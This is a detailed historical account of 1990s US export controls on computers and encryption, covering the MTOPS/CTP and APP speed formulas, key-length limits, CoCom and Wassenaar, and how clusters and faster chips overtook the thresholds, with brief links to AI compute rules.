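# Computing-Speed and Key-Length Thresholds in 1990s US Export Controls, and Their Lessons for AI Rules

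## What were these controls, and what were they meant to prevent?

In the 1990s the United States used thresholds, numbers above which a rule applies, to limit exports of computers and encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of the right key can read it. Exporters needed the government's permission to send computers above a set speed to many foreign buyers, and to export most encryption with keys above a set length. Ordinary processors and groups of linked machines soon exceeded the speed limit, and freely copied software exceeded the key-length limit. Successive administrations repeatedly raised both thresholds. In 2000 the government largely dropped the encryption limits, and in 2006 it replaced its measure of computer speed.

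### Licenses and the two lists

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or user. About 95 percent of exported items don't require one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. For the rest, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that now handles most commercial licensing, considers the destination, the end use and the end user as well as the item itself. Under the computer rules of 1996, for example, an exporter could ship a moderately fast computer to a German bank or a civilian buyer in China without a license, but needed one to ship it to a Russian weapons laboratory.

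The Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covered dual-use items (products with both civilian and military uses), including computers. The State Department's Munitions List covered arms and, until the end of 1996, most strong encryption. Which list a product was on mattered a good deal to its exporter, as a comparison in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) shows.

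| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Inherently military character, by broad category | Performance parameters |
| Time allowed for a decision | As long as necessary | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Very specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Equivalent products sold abroad | Officials may ignore them | Officials must consider them by law |
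| Review of the entries | No periodic review | Periodic review required |
| Challenge before a judge | No | Yes |

A speed threshold suited the Commerce list, which defines its items by performance. Officials also had to review old entries on the list and consider foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get an equivalent product from a source outside the control. Much of the later argument over computers was about foreign availability.

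Encryption controls began at the State Department, whose regulations treated practically any system able to keep information secret as a munition. The government loosened this in steps from 1983, and by the early 1990s it was transferring control of some products to the Commerce Department, including mass-market software with short, 40-bit keys. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered the rest transferred, except encryption designed or adapted for military use. His reasons, given in the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), were that civilians increasingly relied on encryption for privacy and that the market for it mattered to the US economy. The Commerce Department published its rule in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30.

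Clinton kept case-by-case review for the products after their transfer and applied the controls to all destinations. He also directed that posting encryption software on an internet site that foreigners could access would count as an export, unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

A national license requirement achieves little if another country sells the same machine without one. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members, 17 countries by the end, were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and they met in Paris to negotiate common lists of restricted technology. CoCom had no treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a recent article on its lessons for controls against China,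 describes an informal "gentlemen's agreement" that suited governments anxious to play down trade discrimination. For exports that required CoCom approval, however, any member could veto another member's sale, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, part of a congressional inquiry into technology transfers to China.

Enforcement was weaker than the veto suggests. Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States controlled re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another. In the best-known breach, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with restricted machine tools and their controls in the early 1980s, and Soviet submarines became quieter.

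Opinions differ on how well CoCom restricted computer exports. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study funded by the Commerce Department, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged the policy effective "beyond reasonable expectations" and knew of few cases in which an adversary had covertly obtained and used a Western high-performance computer. Galeev and Sastry list smuggled mainframes, industrial control computers and some supercomputers, and regard enforcement as CoCom's great weakness. The two sources may disagree partly because they counted different things, since the Stanford study focused on the fastest machines. Smuggling cases are also hard to count.

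By the early 1980s, Japanese manufacturers could compete with American supercomputer makers, and CoCom's lists did not cover sales to non-Communist countries that might be building nuclear weapons. In 1984, the United States and Japan made a separate arrangement to coordinate supercomputer exports to third countries.

After the Cold War, CoCom's members no longer agreed on which countries their controls should target. Their representatives decided in November 1993 to end CoCom, and it ceased to exist on March 31, 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, is named after the suburb of The Hague where governments agreed on it in December 1995. They adopted its founding document on July 12, 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997).

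The Wassenaar Arrangement is a much looser body. It has a common control list, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, and members no longer have a veto. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, adds that no rule stops one member from "undercutting" another by making a sale that the other has refused. The arrangement names no target countries, and its 42 current members include Russia but not China. The common list still has practical effect. In September 2026 the European Commission updated its own dual-use list, partly to match decisions that Wassenaar members had made in 2025, and added some advanced computing chips (*EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

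Because of this change, the US government had to choose its own targets for the computer limits and hope that other producers would choose similarly. In 1996 it sorted the world into four tiers. The stricter speed thresholds applied to Tier 3, which included China, Russia and India, while the few countries in Tier 4 could buy essentially no such computers.

### What officials feared

The first concern with fast computers was nuclear weapons. When the United States and Japan renewed their arrangement in 1991, the White House said the concern was the development of nuclear weapons and missiles. President George H. W. Bush later told Congress that computers also mattered for cryptology (the making and breaking of codes), strategic defense and hunting submarines.

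Engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, but a fast computer lets a designer simulate how a warhead would behave instead of exploding one. Such simulations depend on data and computer codes that come partly from real tests, and few countries have these. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that a country that has them can run fewer tests or none, and can thereby hide its progress. A country without them gains much less from a fast computer.

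The Department of Energy reached a similar view in a study it finished in June 1998. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), summarized the findings in *Export Controls* (1998). The department expected fast computers to help China's nuclear weapons program most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. It thought a new nuclear state would probably be able to build only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers were enough. There was therefore more reason to fear that existing nuclear powers would use imported computers to refine their arsenals than that a new country would use them to build its first bomb.

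The case for controls was less specific outside the nuclear field. Officials cited conventional weapons, battlefield management and code-breaking, but GAO found that they had not worked out how particular countries would use fast computers for these purposes, or at what speeds. The Defense Department objected that it had "considered" the risks in 1995, but it gave the auditors no new documents to show how.

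Code-breaking connected the two controls. The simplest attack on a cipher is brute-force search, which means trying every possible key until one works. A faster computer tries more keys in the same time, so a foreign government with a supercomputer might read messages that it otherwise could not.

Good encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading the foreign communications they intercepted. The National Research Council's committee, after talking to senior officials, concluded that the export controls on encryption had two main purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to listen in would shrink in the long run whatever they did, so they aimed to gain time. The second was to let the government learn in detail what companies' products could do and influence which encryption reached the international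 market, since companies had to approach the government before exporting. Clinton's 1996 order added a law-enforcement concern, that international criminal organizations would use encryption products.

The government also had reasons to limit the controls. In Senate testimony, GAO (2000) described computer export policy as balancing the economic interest in selling abroad against the security interests in keeping a military advantage and slowing the spread of weapons technology. Encryption posed a further difficulty because the businesses that wanted strong products were often protecting their own information from theft.

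### Why regulators chose a number

For the first seven years of their 1984 arrangement on supercomputer exports, the United States and Japan controlled a list of ten or so named machines. The American government never published the terms, and Goodman and colleagues report that manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary and suspected that their Japanese rivals had an easier time. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS rating from its specifications, using a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP).

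A published threshold is objective, so two makers of equally fast machines get the same answer. A product can be checked against it before the sale, and the exporter doesn't have to guess at an official's opinion. A customer's intention to design warheads can't be checked this way. For mass-market encryption software with 40-bit keys, the State Department used a procedure called the "vector test". It sent the vendor sample data and a key, and the vendor encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. If the result matched the known correct answer, the product moved automatically to the Commerce list.

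The weakness of a numerical threshold is that it measures something easy to observe in place of the danger that officials care about. A computer's speed rating contains no information about the buyer, the buyer's test data or the skill of the buyer's engineers. It is also an imperfect guide to the machine itself. GAO cautioned that a higher rating in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) indicates greater raw speed in principle, but not how well a given computer will perform a given task.

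Speed was only a proxy for military importance, so the limits could restrict the wrong computers and miss important military uses. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a computer maker in Silicon Valley, early in 1993, an employee urged him to lift the supercomputer limits because the company's workstations now exceeded them. Goodman and colleagues found that some military uses depended on fast communication between computers, which the speed formula did not reflect. When the government replaced the formula, it conceded in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the old rating equated cheap off-the-shelf systems with special-order machines of greater military significance.

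Key length has the same limitation, because a long key protects a bank and a smuggler equally well. Regulators knew this and also considered who would use a product and for what. They gave the easier Commerce treatment to products intended only for banking or money transactions, however strong their encryption, and they generally granted US-controlled firms licenses to use strong encryption internally abroad. Each exception fitted the rules a little better to the danger but also made them harder to follow.

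### Rates, totals and keys

An operation here is one elementary step of calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations per second is a measure of speed. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS can in theory carry out 2 billion operations every second.

A total amount of computing is the rate multiplied by the time. A computer that performs 2 billion operations per second completes about 173 trillion in a day, and a machine half as fast reaches the same total in two days. The usual unit for large totals is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic in the number format that scientific programs use. The matching rate is FLOP per second. A limit on a rate applies to a machine, so an official can check it before anyone uses the machine, whereas a limit on a total applies to a piece of work, however many machines share it and however long they take.

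Key length is the number of bits (0s and 1s) in an encryption key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an 8-bit key has 256 possible values and a 9-bit key has 512. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and a computer testing a million keys per second would need nearly 13 days to try them all. The time such a brute-force search takes depends on both the key length and the speed of the available computers.

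Rules on artificial intelligence again use such numbers, with rates for chips and totals for the training of models.

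## How was a computer's speed turned into a legal number?

Before composite theoretical performance (CTP), American exporters rated most computers by their "processing data rate", roughly the number of bits a machine could process per second. They calculated it by adding the bits in an instruction to the bits in the number it worked on, using a weighted sum, and dividing by the time the instruction took. For supercomputers, officials used millions of floating-point operations per second (Mflops). Their first published proposal, in December 1988, set the threshold at 160 Mflops, which Goodman and colleagues identify as the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer.

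The processing data rate worked poorly for machines with several processors. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a study sponsored by the Commerce Department, gives an example from a rule on exports to China, which Commerce had since revised. For computers with more than 72 million bits of memory, the rule capped the rate at 100 million bits per second. It rated processors one at a time if each had its own memory, so a machine with 16 processors of 88 million bits per second each could pass. A machine with only two of these processors failed if they shared a memory, because the rule added three quarters of the second processor's rate to the first's, for a total of 154 million bits per second.

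CoCom adopted CTP in June 1990, a year before the United States and Japan did, and the Commerce Department published the formula in February 1992.

### The three steps

The calculation starts with what the regulations call a "computing element", usually a circuit that does arithmetic or logic. One processor chip can contain several. The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) sets out the calculation in three steps, and the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) uses the same main coefficients.

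The exporter first finds each element's effective calculating rate, R. For floating-point arithmetic, R is how many million additions or multiplications the element can do per second, whichever is greater. For whole-number arithmetic, it is one third of the number of additions. Many processors start a new operation every clock cycle, though each takes several cycles to finish, and these are counted as doing one operation per cycle. If a processor can add and multiply in the same cycle, the adder and the multiplier count as two elements.

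Next comes an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in the numbers being processed. Longer numbers allow more precise results, so operations on them count for more. The adjustment is

L = 1/3 + word length/96

which gives 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. Multiplying R by L gives the element's theoretical performance, TP. If the element can handle several word lengths, the exporter uses the one with the highest result.

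Finally, the exporter lists the elements from fastest to slowest and adds them up:

CTP = TP1 + (C2 × TP2) + (C3 × TP3) + … + (Cn × TPn)

The fastest element counts in full. Each C is a discount that depends on how closely the elements are connected.

| Position of the element | C if the elements share memory | C if they have separate memories |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 | 0.75 × k |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.75 | 0.60 × k |
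| 65th to 256th | 0.75 | 0.45 × k |
| 257th onwards | 0.75 | 0.30 × k |

The factor k reflects the speed of the links and equals the total data rate of an element's channels in megabytes per second, divided by 20 and capped at 1. The regulations waived k for the 2nd to 12th elements if those elements were faster than 50 MTOPS, and allowed a lower C for some slow machines whose processors took turns using a single memory channel. In a machine with both shared and separate memory, the exporter added up each group of elements that shared a memory, then combined the groups.

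These rules applied only to processors that shared memory or were connected by special hardware. Exporters did not add up the speeds of computers linked by an office network or by software. This gap later made clusters (separate computers networked to work on one problem) a way to get around the threshold.

### One processor, then thirty-two

The DEC 3000 Model 500, a workstation that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1992, had a single Alpha processor running at 150 million cycles per second. In each cycle the chip could start one floating-point operation and one whole-number operation, both on 64-bit numbers. It therefore had two computing elements:

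- Floating-point: R = 150 and L = 1, so TP = 150.
- Whole-number: R = 150/3 = 50 and L = 1, so TP = 50.
- CTP = 150 + (0.75 × 50) = 187.5 MTOPS.

This desktop machine was just below the supercomputer threshold at the time, which was 195 MTOPS. A 200 MHz version comes out at 250 MTOPS, so it would have counted as a supercomputer.

Cray's T3D, a supercomputer introduced in 1993, used the same 150-megahertz chip in large numbers. In a T3D with 32 processors, each processor has its own memory, and the links between them carry far more than 20 megabytes per second, so k is 1. Each processor alone rates 187.5 MTOPS, as in the workstation. The regulations number the computing elements, not the processors. Each chip has two elements, so the 17th processor starts at element 33 and gets the lower coefficient.

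- First processor: 187.5
- Next 15 processors: 15 × 0.75 × 187.5 = 2,109.4
- Last 16 processors: 16 × 0.60 × 187.5 = 1,800
- CTP = 4,097 MTOPS, to the nearest whole number.

Without the discounts, the total would be 6,000. If the buyer had the same 32 chips in separate workstations on an office network, each workstation would keep its own rating of 187.5, and there would be no total.

The formula also left room for dispute over the T3D. Its processors had separate memories, but each could read and write the others' directly. If officials treated this as shared memory, every element after the first would get a weight of 0.75, and the rating would rise to about 4,838 MTOPS. Lawrence had described the same difficulty with the processing data rate in 1989. Fifteen years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) was still adding guidance on how to calculate CTP for machines with "non-uniform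 memory access", in which a processor reaches some parts of the memory faster than others.

### What the rating left out

While the Commerce Department was preparing the rule, Gordon Bell, a computer designer who worked for a manufacturer, argued in a magazine column, *If you like pointless exercises*, that CTP had "no physical significance". He said no machine could ever deliver its CTP on a real program, because the formula mixed different kinds of operation with arbitrary constants. A machine that did fast logical operations on 16-bit data could get the same rating as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The formula's coefficients support his point. A whole-number addition counts for a third of a floating-point operation, and the 16-bit word length halves that, so six 16-bit additions count as much as one 64-bit floating-point operation. The additions are a poor substitute in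 simulations of explosions or airflow, which need precise arithmetic.

This became a bigger problem when makers of ordinary PC processors added sound and video instructions, which perform many operations on short numbers at once. By 2006, according to the Federal Register, these instructions caused CTP to overstate the scientific computing power of such machines by up to a factor of two.

CTP also left out the size and speed of a computer's memory, although it did take into account whether processors shared it. A processor that spent most of its time waiting for data therefore had the same CTP as one that never waited. For processors with separate memories, the formula included the speed of the links between them, but k stopped rising at 20 megabytes per second. Links of 300 megabytes per second so raised a machine's CTP no more than links of 20, even though they let it handle problems in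 which the processors constantly exchange results.

Two machines with equal ratings could therefore perform very differently in practice. The clearest example was the vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* compares it to an assembly line and calls it especially useful for scientific work. Vector machines did well on weather models and other programs that repeat the same arithmetic over large tables of data. A collection of cheap processors could reach the same CTP but take much longer to run these programs. The cheap processors might do just as well on a job that splits into many independent pieces, such as trying encryption keys.

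Bell proposed measuring computers with benchmarks (standard test programs) chosen to match the use the government wanted to control, such as weapons calculations or code-breaking. This would have better measured the abilities the government was concerned about, but benchmark results depend on the software and how carefully it has been tuned, and running a test requires a working machine. An exporter could calculate CTP from the specifications alone. The regulations counted two parts of a machine as working at the same time if this was claimed in a manual or even a sales brochure.

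Bell seems too generous in preferring the old processing data rate, which one could at least check by experiment. Lawrence found people assigning different rates to the same computer because they read the definitions differently. In one of the Defense Department's own examples, a different assumption about overlapping operations would have cut the calculated execution time by 25 percent and so raised the rate by a third.

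A rating describes one configuration of a machine, so later upgrades were a separate difficulty. A computer whose processors share memory and are each rated at 200 MTOPS has a CTP of 350 MTOPS with two processors and 1,250 MTOPS with eight. A buyer who orders two and adds six later has a machine rated more than three times as high as the one on the export papers. The regulations tried to prevent this by controlling add-on circuit boards designed to combine processors, if the combination could exceed the threshold. They exempted boards for product families whose largest version stayed below it. This covered the obvious cases, but officials now had to consider how fast a computer could become as well as how fast it was when it left the factory.

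### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2000 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to consider, among other things, replacing MTOPS. Commerce convened them in 2004, and they agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP). The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted APP in December 2005, and it took effect in the United States on April 24, 2006.

APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies the number of these that each processor can do per cycle by its cycles per second, which gives a peak rate R. Each rate then gets a weight, W:

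APP = (W1 × R1) + (W2 × R2) + … + (Wn × Rn)

The weighting factor W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Adjusted peak performance (APP) is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The 32-processor T3D has a peak of 4.8 billion 64-bit operations per second, so its APP is 0.3 × 0.0048, or 0.00144 WT. The new threshold was 0.75 WT, about 500 times the T3D's APP.

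The weights separate machines that had been grouped together under CTP. Suppose two computers each have a peak speed of one trillion 64-bit operations per second. The one built from vector processors has an APP of 0.9 WT, which is above the threshold, while the one built from ordinary processors has an APP of 0.3 WT, which is well below it. Officials based the ratio between the weights on how the two types performed across a range of applications and on Linpack, a benchmark that solves large systems of equations. They described the 0.3 as a "rough approximation" because ordinary machines varied widely in efficiency.

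Before they settled on APP, officials had also considered simply counting processors, or adding the speed of memory and of the links to the formula. The Federal Register explains that each alternative raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. The choice of 64-bit arithmetic removed the inflation from short numbers, and the sum no longer needed a table of discounts. It was easier to calculate, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* still offered exporters a "practitioner's guide" to it. A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic counts as zero, however fast it is at anything else. (The total processing performance measure in US rules on AI chips counts operations on shorter numbers again, in proportion to their length.)

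The old unit, MTOPS, had no fixed conversion rate to the new one, WT. To convert most of its other computer thresholds, the government found a chip whose CTP matched the old number, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. An old threshold of 6 MTOPS, for instance, corresponded roughly to Intel's 386 processor and became 0.00001 WT.

APP is still a theoretical peak, and it takes even less account of the connections between processors than CTP did. Under the old formula, slow links and large numbers of processors reduced the rating. Under APP, the thousandth processor adds as much as the first if special hardware joins them, but computers on an ordinary network are still not added together. The formula still leaves out memory size and speed, except as the two weights reflect them on average. The definition of a vector processor also creates a sharp cutoff, because it requires at least two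 vector units and eight vector registers (small stores inside the chip) that hold at least 64 numbers each. A chip whose registers hold only 32 numbers gets a third of the weight, however fast it runs real programs.

It is hard to judge how well officials tested APP. The Defense Department said officials had calculated APP for the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, and found the results consistent with the department's benchmark data on comparable machines. GAO objected in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the agencies had not documented how many machines they compared, or whether any were in the countries of concern. The President had told Congress that APP was more accurate than MTOPS and easier to calculate, but GAO had not assessed whether it was the best alternative.

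## How did ordinary computers overtake the limits?

Between 1993 and 2002, two presidents raised the American speed threshold from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO counted seven revisions. Officials usually justified them by saying that computers at the old level were on general sale or soon would be.

The computer industry pressed for the first increase in the threshold. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes vigorous lobbying by electronics firms during the 1992 election campaign and President Clinton's first year in office. In June 1993 an executive of Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, complained that American companies were losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers outside CoCom. That autumn the administration announced a new threshold of 2,000 MTOPS. Japan, the other party to the supercomputer agreement, protested that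 the United States had acted alone, and accepted only 1,500. The Commerce Department put the 1,500 threshold into effect in February 1994 but was still seeking 2,000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994).

The US threshold reached 2,000 MTOPS in January 1996, when the government also introduced the four country tiers. Tier 3 had separate levels for civilian and military buyers. Tier 2, a group of lower-risk countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, had a level of 10,000, which rose to 45,000 by August 2000. The government merged Tier 2 into Tier 1 a few months later. The table shows the Tier 3 levels, above which an exporter needed a license.

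| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1993 (before the tiers) | 2,000, but 1,500 in practice | Same | American makers of PCs and workstations should be able to compete abroad |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | The government wanted to tailor its controls |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 | Servers with four and eight Intel processors would be on sale by July 2000 |
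| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 | Faster mass-market processors would arrive within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS would arrive in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Computer controls no longer had a meaningful standard |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would arrive in early 2002 |

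The final threshold was 974 times the original 195 MTOPS. Over the eight and a quarter years from autumn 1993 to January 2002, it doubled about every ten months, or grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. This slightly exaggerates the pace because the 195 MTOPS level dated from 1991. Counting from then, each doubling took a little over a year.

The increases were also uneven. The government left the thresholds unchanged for three and a half years after January 1996, then made five increases in 30 months. The threshold for military buyers rose 95-fold between 1996 and 2002, compared with 27-fold for civilian buyers, because the government stopped distinguishing between the two in 2000.

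Officials set the new levels according to what they thought they could still control. In July 1999 the President told Congress that computers at every speed had significant military uses, and that no threshold could separate the dangerous machines from the rest. American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and from January 2000 a military buyer in Russia or China could import such a machine without a license. GAO objected that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so an outsider could not check whether a computer met either description.

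### Faster processors

A fast single-processor workstation was rated at about 188 MTOPS in 1992. Ten years later, Intel was selling an Itanium chip rated at 6,500 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, which is about 35 times as much. Faster chips explain only part of the thousandfold increase in the threshold. The other factor of 28 arose because the threshold roughly matched a single-processor desktop in 1993 but a 32-processor server in 2002.

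Still, the chips alone were enough to cause problems at the lower thresholds. In October 1999 GAO collected manufacturers' estimates for processors on sale or soon to be. Dashes mark combinations that manufacturers did not offer or that had no estimate.

| Processor | On sale | One processor (MTOPS) | Four processors | Eight processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium III Xeon, 550 MHz | October 1999 | 1,283 | 4,584 | 8,983 |
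| AMD Athlon, 700 MHz | October 1999 | 2,130 | – | – |
| Motorola G4, 400 MHz | October 1999 | 2,469 | – | – |
| Intel Pentium III Xeon, 750 MHz | By July 2000 | 1,750 | 6,250 | 12,251 |
| Motorola G4, 750 MHz | By July 2000 | 4,630 | – | – |

The Athlon and the G4 were chips for personal computers, and each exceeded 2,000 MTOPS by itself. That speed was still the threshold for military buyers in Tier 3 countries, and sellers also had to notify the government before sending any faster computer to a civilian there.

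Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer introduced in 1999, used the Motorola chip, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer, which was true only in a narrow sense. A 400 MHz model exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS level, so Apple needed a license to sell one to the Chinese army. But the civilian threshold had risen to 12,300 that July, so a Chinese design studio could buy one without a license once the US government had received notice. The G4 also owed much of its high rating to the short-number instructions that the CTP formula overvalued. Both requirements stopped applying to the G4 within months, when the military threshold and the notice level rose to 6,500.

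In 2000, Japan placed export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 games console because officials thought its image processing could help guide missiles. Japan was applying its own rules, not the American threshold, but the cause was the same. Consumers wanted fast graphics, and manufacturers met the demand with hardware that resembled what the controls were meant to restrict.

By 2004 most new desktop computers had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1996 thresholds had still applied, exporters would have needed a US government license to ship ordinary office computers to much of the world.

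### Servers that buyers could enlarge

Upgrades after the sale weakened the limits further. In 1993 the American Electronics Association, a trade group, complained that a mid-range workstation was like "a Lego set" that its owner could turn into a supercomputer. The owner only had to replace the main circuit board with one that had faster processors.

By the late 1990s manufacturers were selling servers with room for four or eight processors. According to GAO's figures, a server with four 550 MHz Xeon processors was rated at 4,584 MTOPS, so a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country could import one when the threshold was 7,000. Each additional processor added about 1,100 MTOPS. Adding three put the server above the threshold, and with all eight it reached 8,983.

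The government responded by basing the threshold on the largest version of a server. In July 1999 it set thresholds of 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 6,500 for military ones. The eight-processor server that Intel expected to be possible a year later was rated at 12,251 MTOPS, 49 below the civilian threshold, and the four-processor version at 6,250. Thresholds set this way rise in jumps, because manufacturers double the number of processors in a server as well as making each one faster.

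GAO doubted that these servers were already beyond control. Manufacturers had introduced the eight-processor Pentium models only that summer. The Defense Department expected millions of four- and eight-processor servers to be sold, but an industry study it had used forecast sales of about 550,000 four-processor servers and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones in 2000. Three of the largest sellers also told GAO that customers who wanted to add a Pentium III had to come back to the company to have the chip modified first. The seller could then refuse to help or tell the government. The case for raising the limits was therefore stronger for four-processor servers than for eight-processor ones, but officials had not separated the two.

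American firms and their partners dominated the market for these machines, and the German and Japanese competitors that officials cited had export controls of their own. Most of what foreign buyers could easily get was American, because the United States freely exported the parts. In 1999, exporters could ship processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China and Russia, and the government did not generally control the other main components of four- and eight-processor computers.

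### Clusters

A buyer who could not import a fast computer could connect many slower ones into a cluster. The parts were personal computers or workstations below the threshold, ordinary network equipment, and software that anyone could download. Because CTP did not account for ordinary networks, the cluster had no legal rating.

In May 1999 a technical committee that advised the Commerce Department reported that clusters of readily available parts performed at about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian threshold for Tier 3 at the time. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000. It warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security" and that it was inconsistent to control single machines slower than a cluster.

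GAO reached the same conclusion in December 2000. It found the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled ones. The newest threshold, 28,000 MTOPS, was well under half of what clusters had already achieved. GAO's report included photographs of one cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research center in India, a Tier 3 country. A different Indian facility, which was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programs, was advertising a system built from clustered workstations. Officials at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India had the expertise to build such systems.

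A cluster was harder to use than to build. The Los Alamos officials explained that a computing center has to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between processors, disks and archives. The manufacturer's software does this automatically on a commercial supercomputer, but staff had to do it by hand on a home-made cluster of that period, with less reliable results.

Government agencies never agreed on how much clusters mattered. A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of complete systems from American manufacturers, and it advised against using them to justify lifting controls on every class of computer. The State Department argued in 2002 that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of applications. It added that Los Alamos and Livermore were moving from central mainframes to networks of workstations.

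The State Department's view fits the later direction of the laboratories' own work, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Clusters were much better suited to key searches than to simulations whose parts constantly exchange results. The threshold therefore did little to limit the total computing power a determined country could assemble, though it could still make some kinds of work slower and more laborious.

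### The 1998 act and its waiting period

While computers got faster, Congress made the threshold harder to change. In 1997 the press and Congress learned that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese facilities with possible military links. Congress responded that November with a section of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998.

Under the act, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to verify where the computer was after delivery. To raise the notice level, the President had to send Congress a report and then wait 180 days. The report had to cover the foreign availability of faster computers, all their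 significant military uses and the effect of those uses on national security.

The notices covered many routine sales. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for Tier 3 countries, including 1,924 for China. GAO estimated from licensing records that 141 of them, or 3.4 percent, might have been going to military or other sensitive users. The average rating was 3,568 MTOPS, lower than that of a single G4 chip that Motorola expected to sell by the following summer.

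The 180-day wait applied to the notice level, so the President could raise the license threshold for civilian buyers at once, and he did so in 1999. The civilian threshold rose to 12,300 immediately, while the military threshold stayed at 2,000 until the notice level could rise with it (Federal Register, 1999). For the rest of that year, an American company could sell a Chinese bank an eight-processor server without a license, but it still had to give the government ten days' notice before selling the bank a Power Mac.

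Processor speeds could rise a lot in six months. New designs took longer, but manufacturers released faster versions of existing chips every few months. Motorola expected the G4 to go from 2,469 MTOPS in October 1999 to 3,395 in December and 4,630 by July 2000, an increase of 88 percent in nine months. When the President reported to Congress in August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A chip rated at 6,100 was due that fall, well before the waiting period ended.

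The Federal Register (2000) records that after that report, the license threshold rose to 28,000 MTOPS on October 13, but the notice level had to stay at 12,500 until February 26, 2001. By then President Clinton had already raised the license threshold again, to 85,000. Congress had shortened the wait to 60 days, so the notice level rose to match on March 20, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). Exporters had waited six months for the 28,000 notice level, which was in force for 22 days.

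From March 20 the notice level and the license threshold were the same. Any computer fast enough to require a notice now required a license, so the notice procedure no longer served a purpose.

The wait before each change took effect probably encouraged larger increases. A threshold set at the speed of computers already on sale would have been out of date by the time it took effect, so officials aimed at computers that manufacturers had promised but not yet sold. This made the thresholds depend on the industry's forecasts. Congress had wanted a careful assessment before each increase, but GAO found all the assessments it reviewed inadequate. The President's August 2000 report, for instance, mentioned 22 military applications, while a government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold.

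Verification fell behind too. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 checks in China were outstanding. Some were for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled, and the Chinese authorities had refused access to some of the advanced ones. Clinton had recommended a year earlier that Congress repeal the act's computer provisions. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

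### The dispute over 190,000 MTOPS

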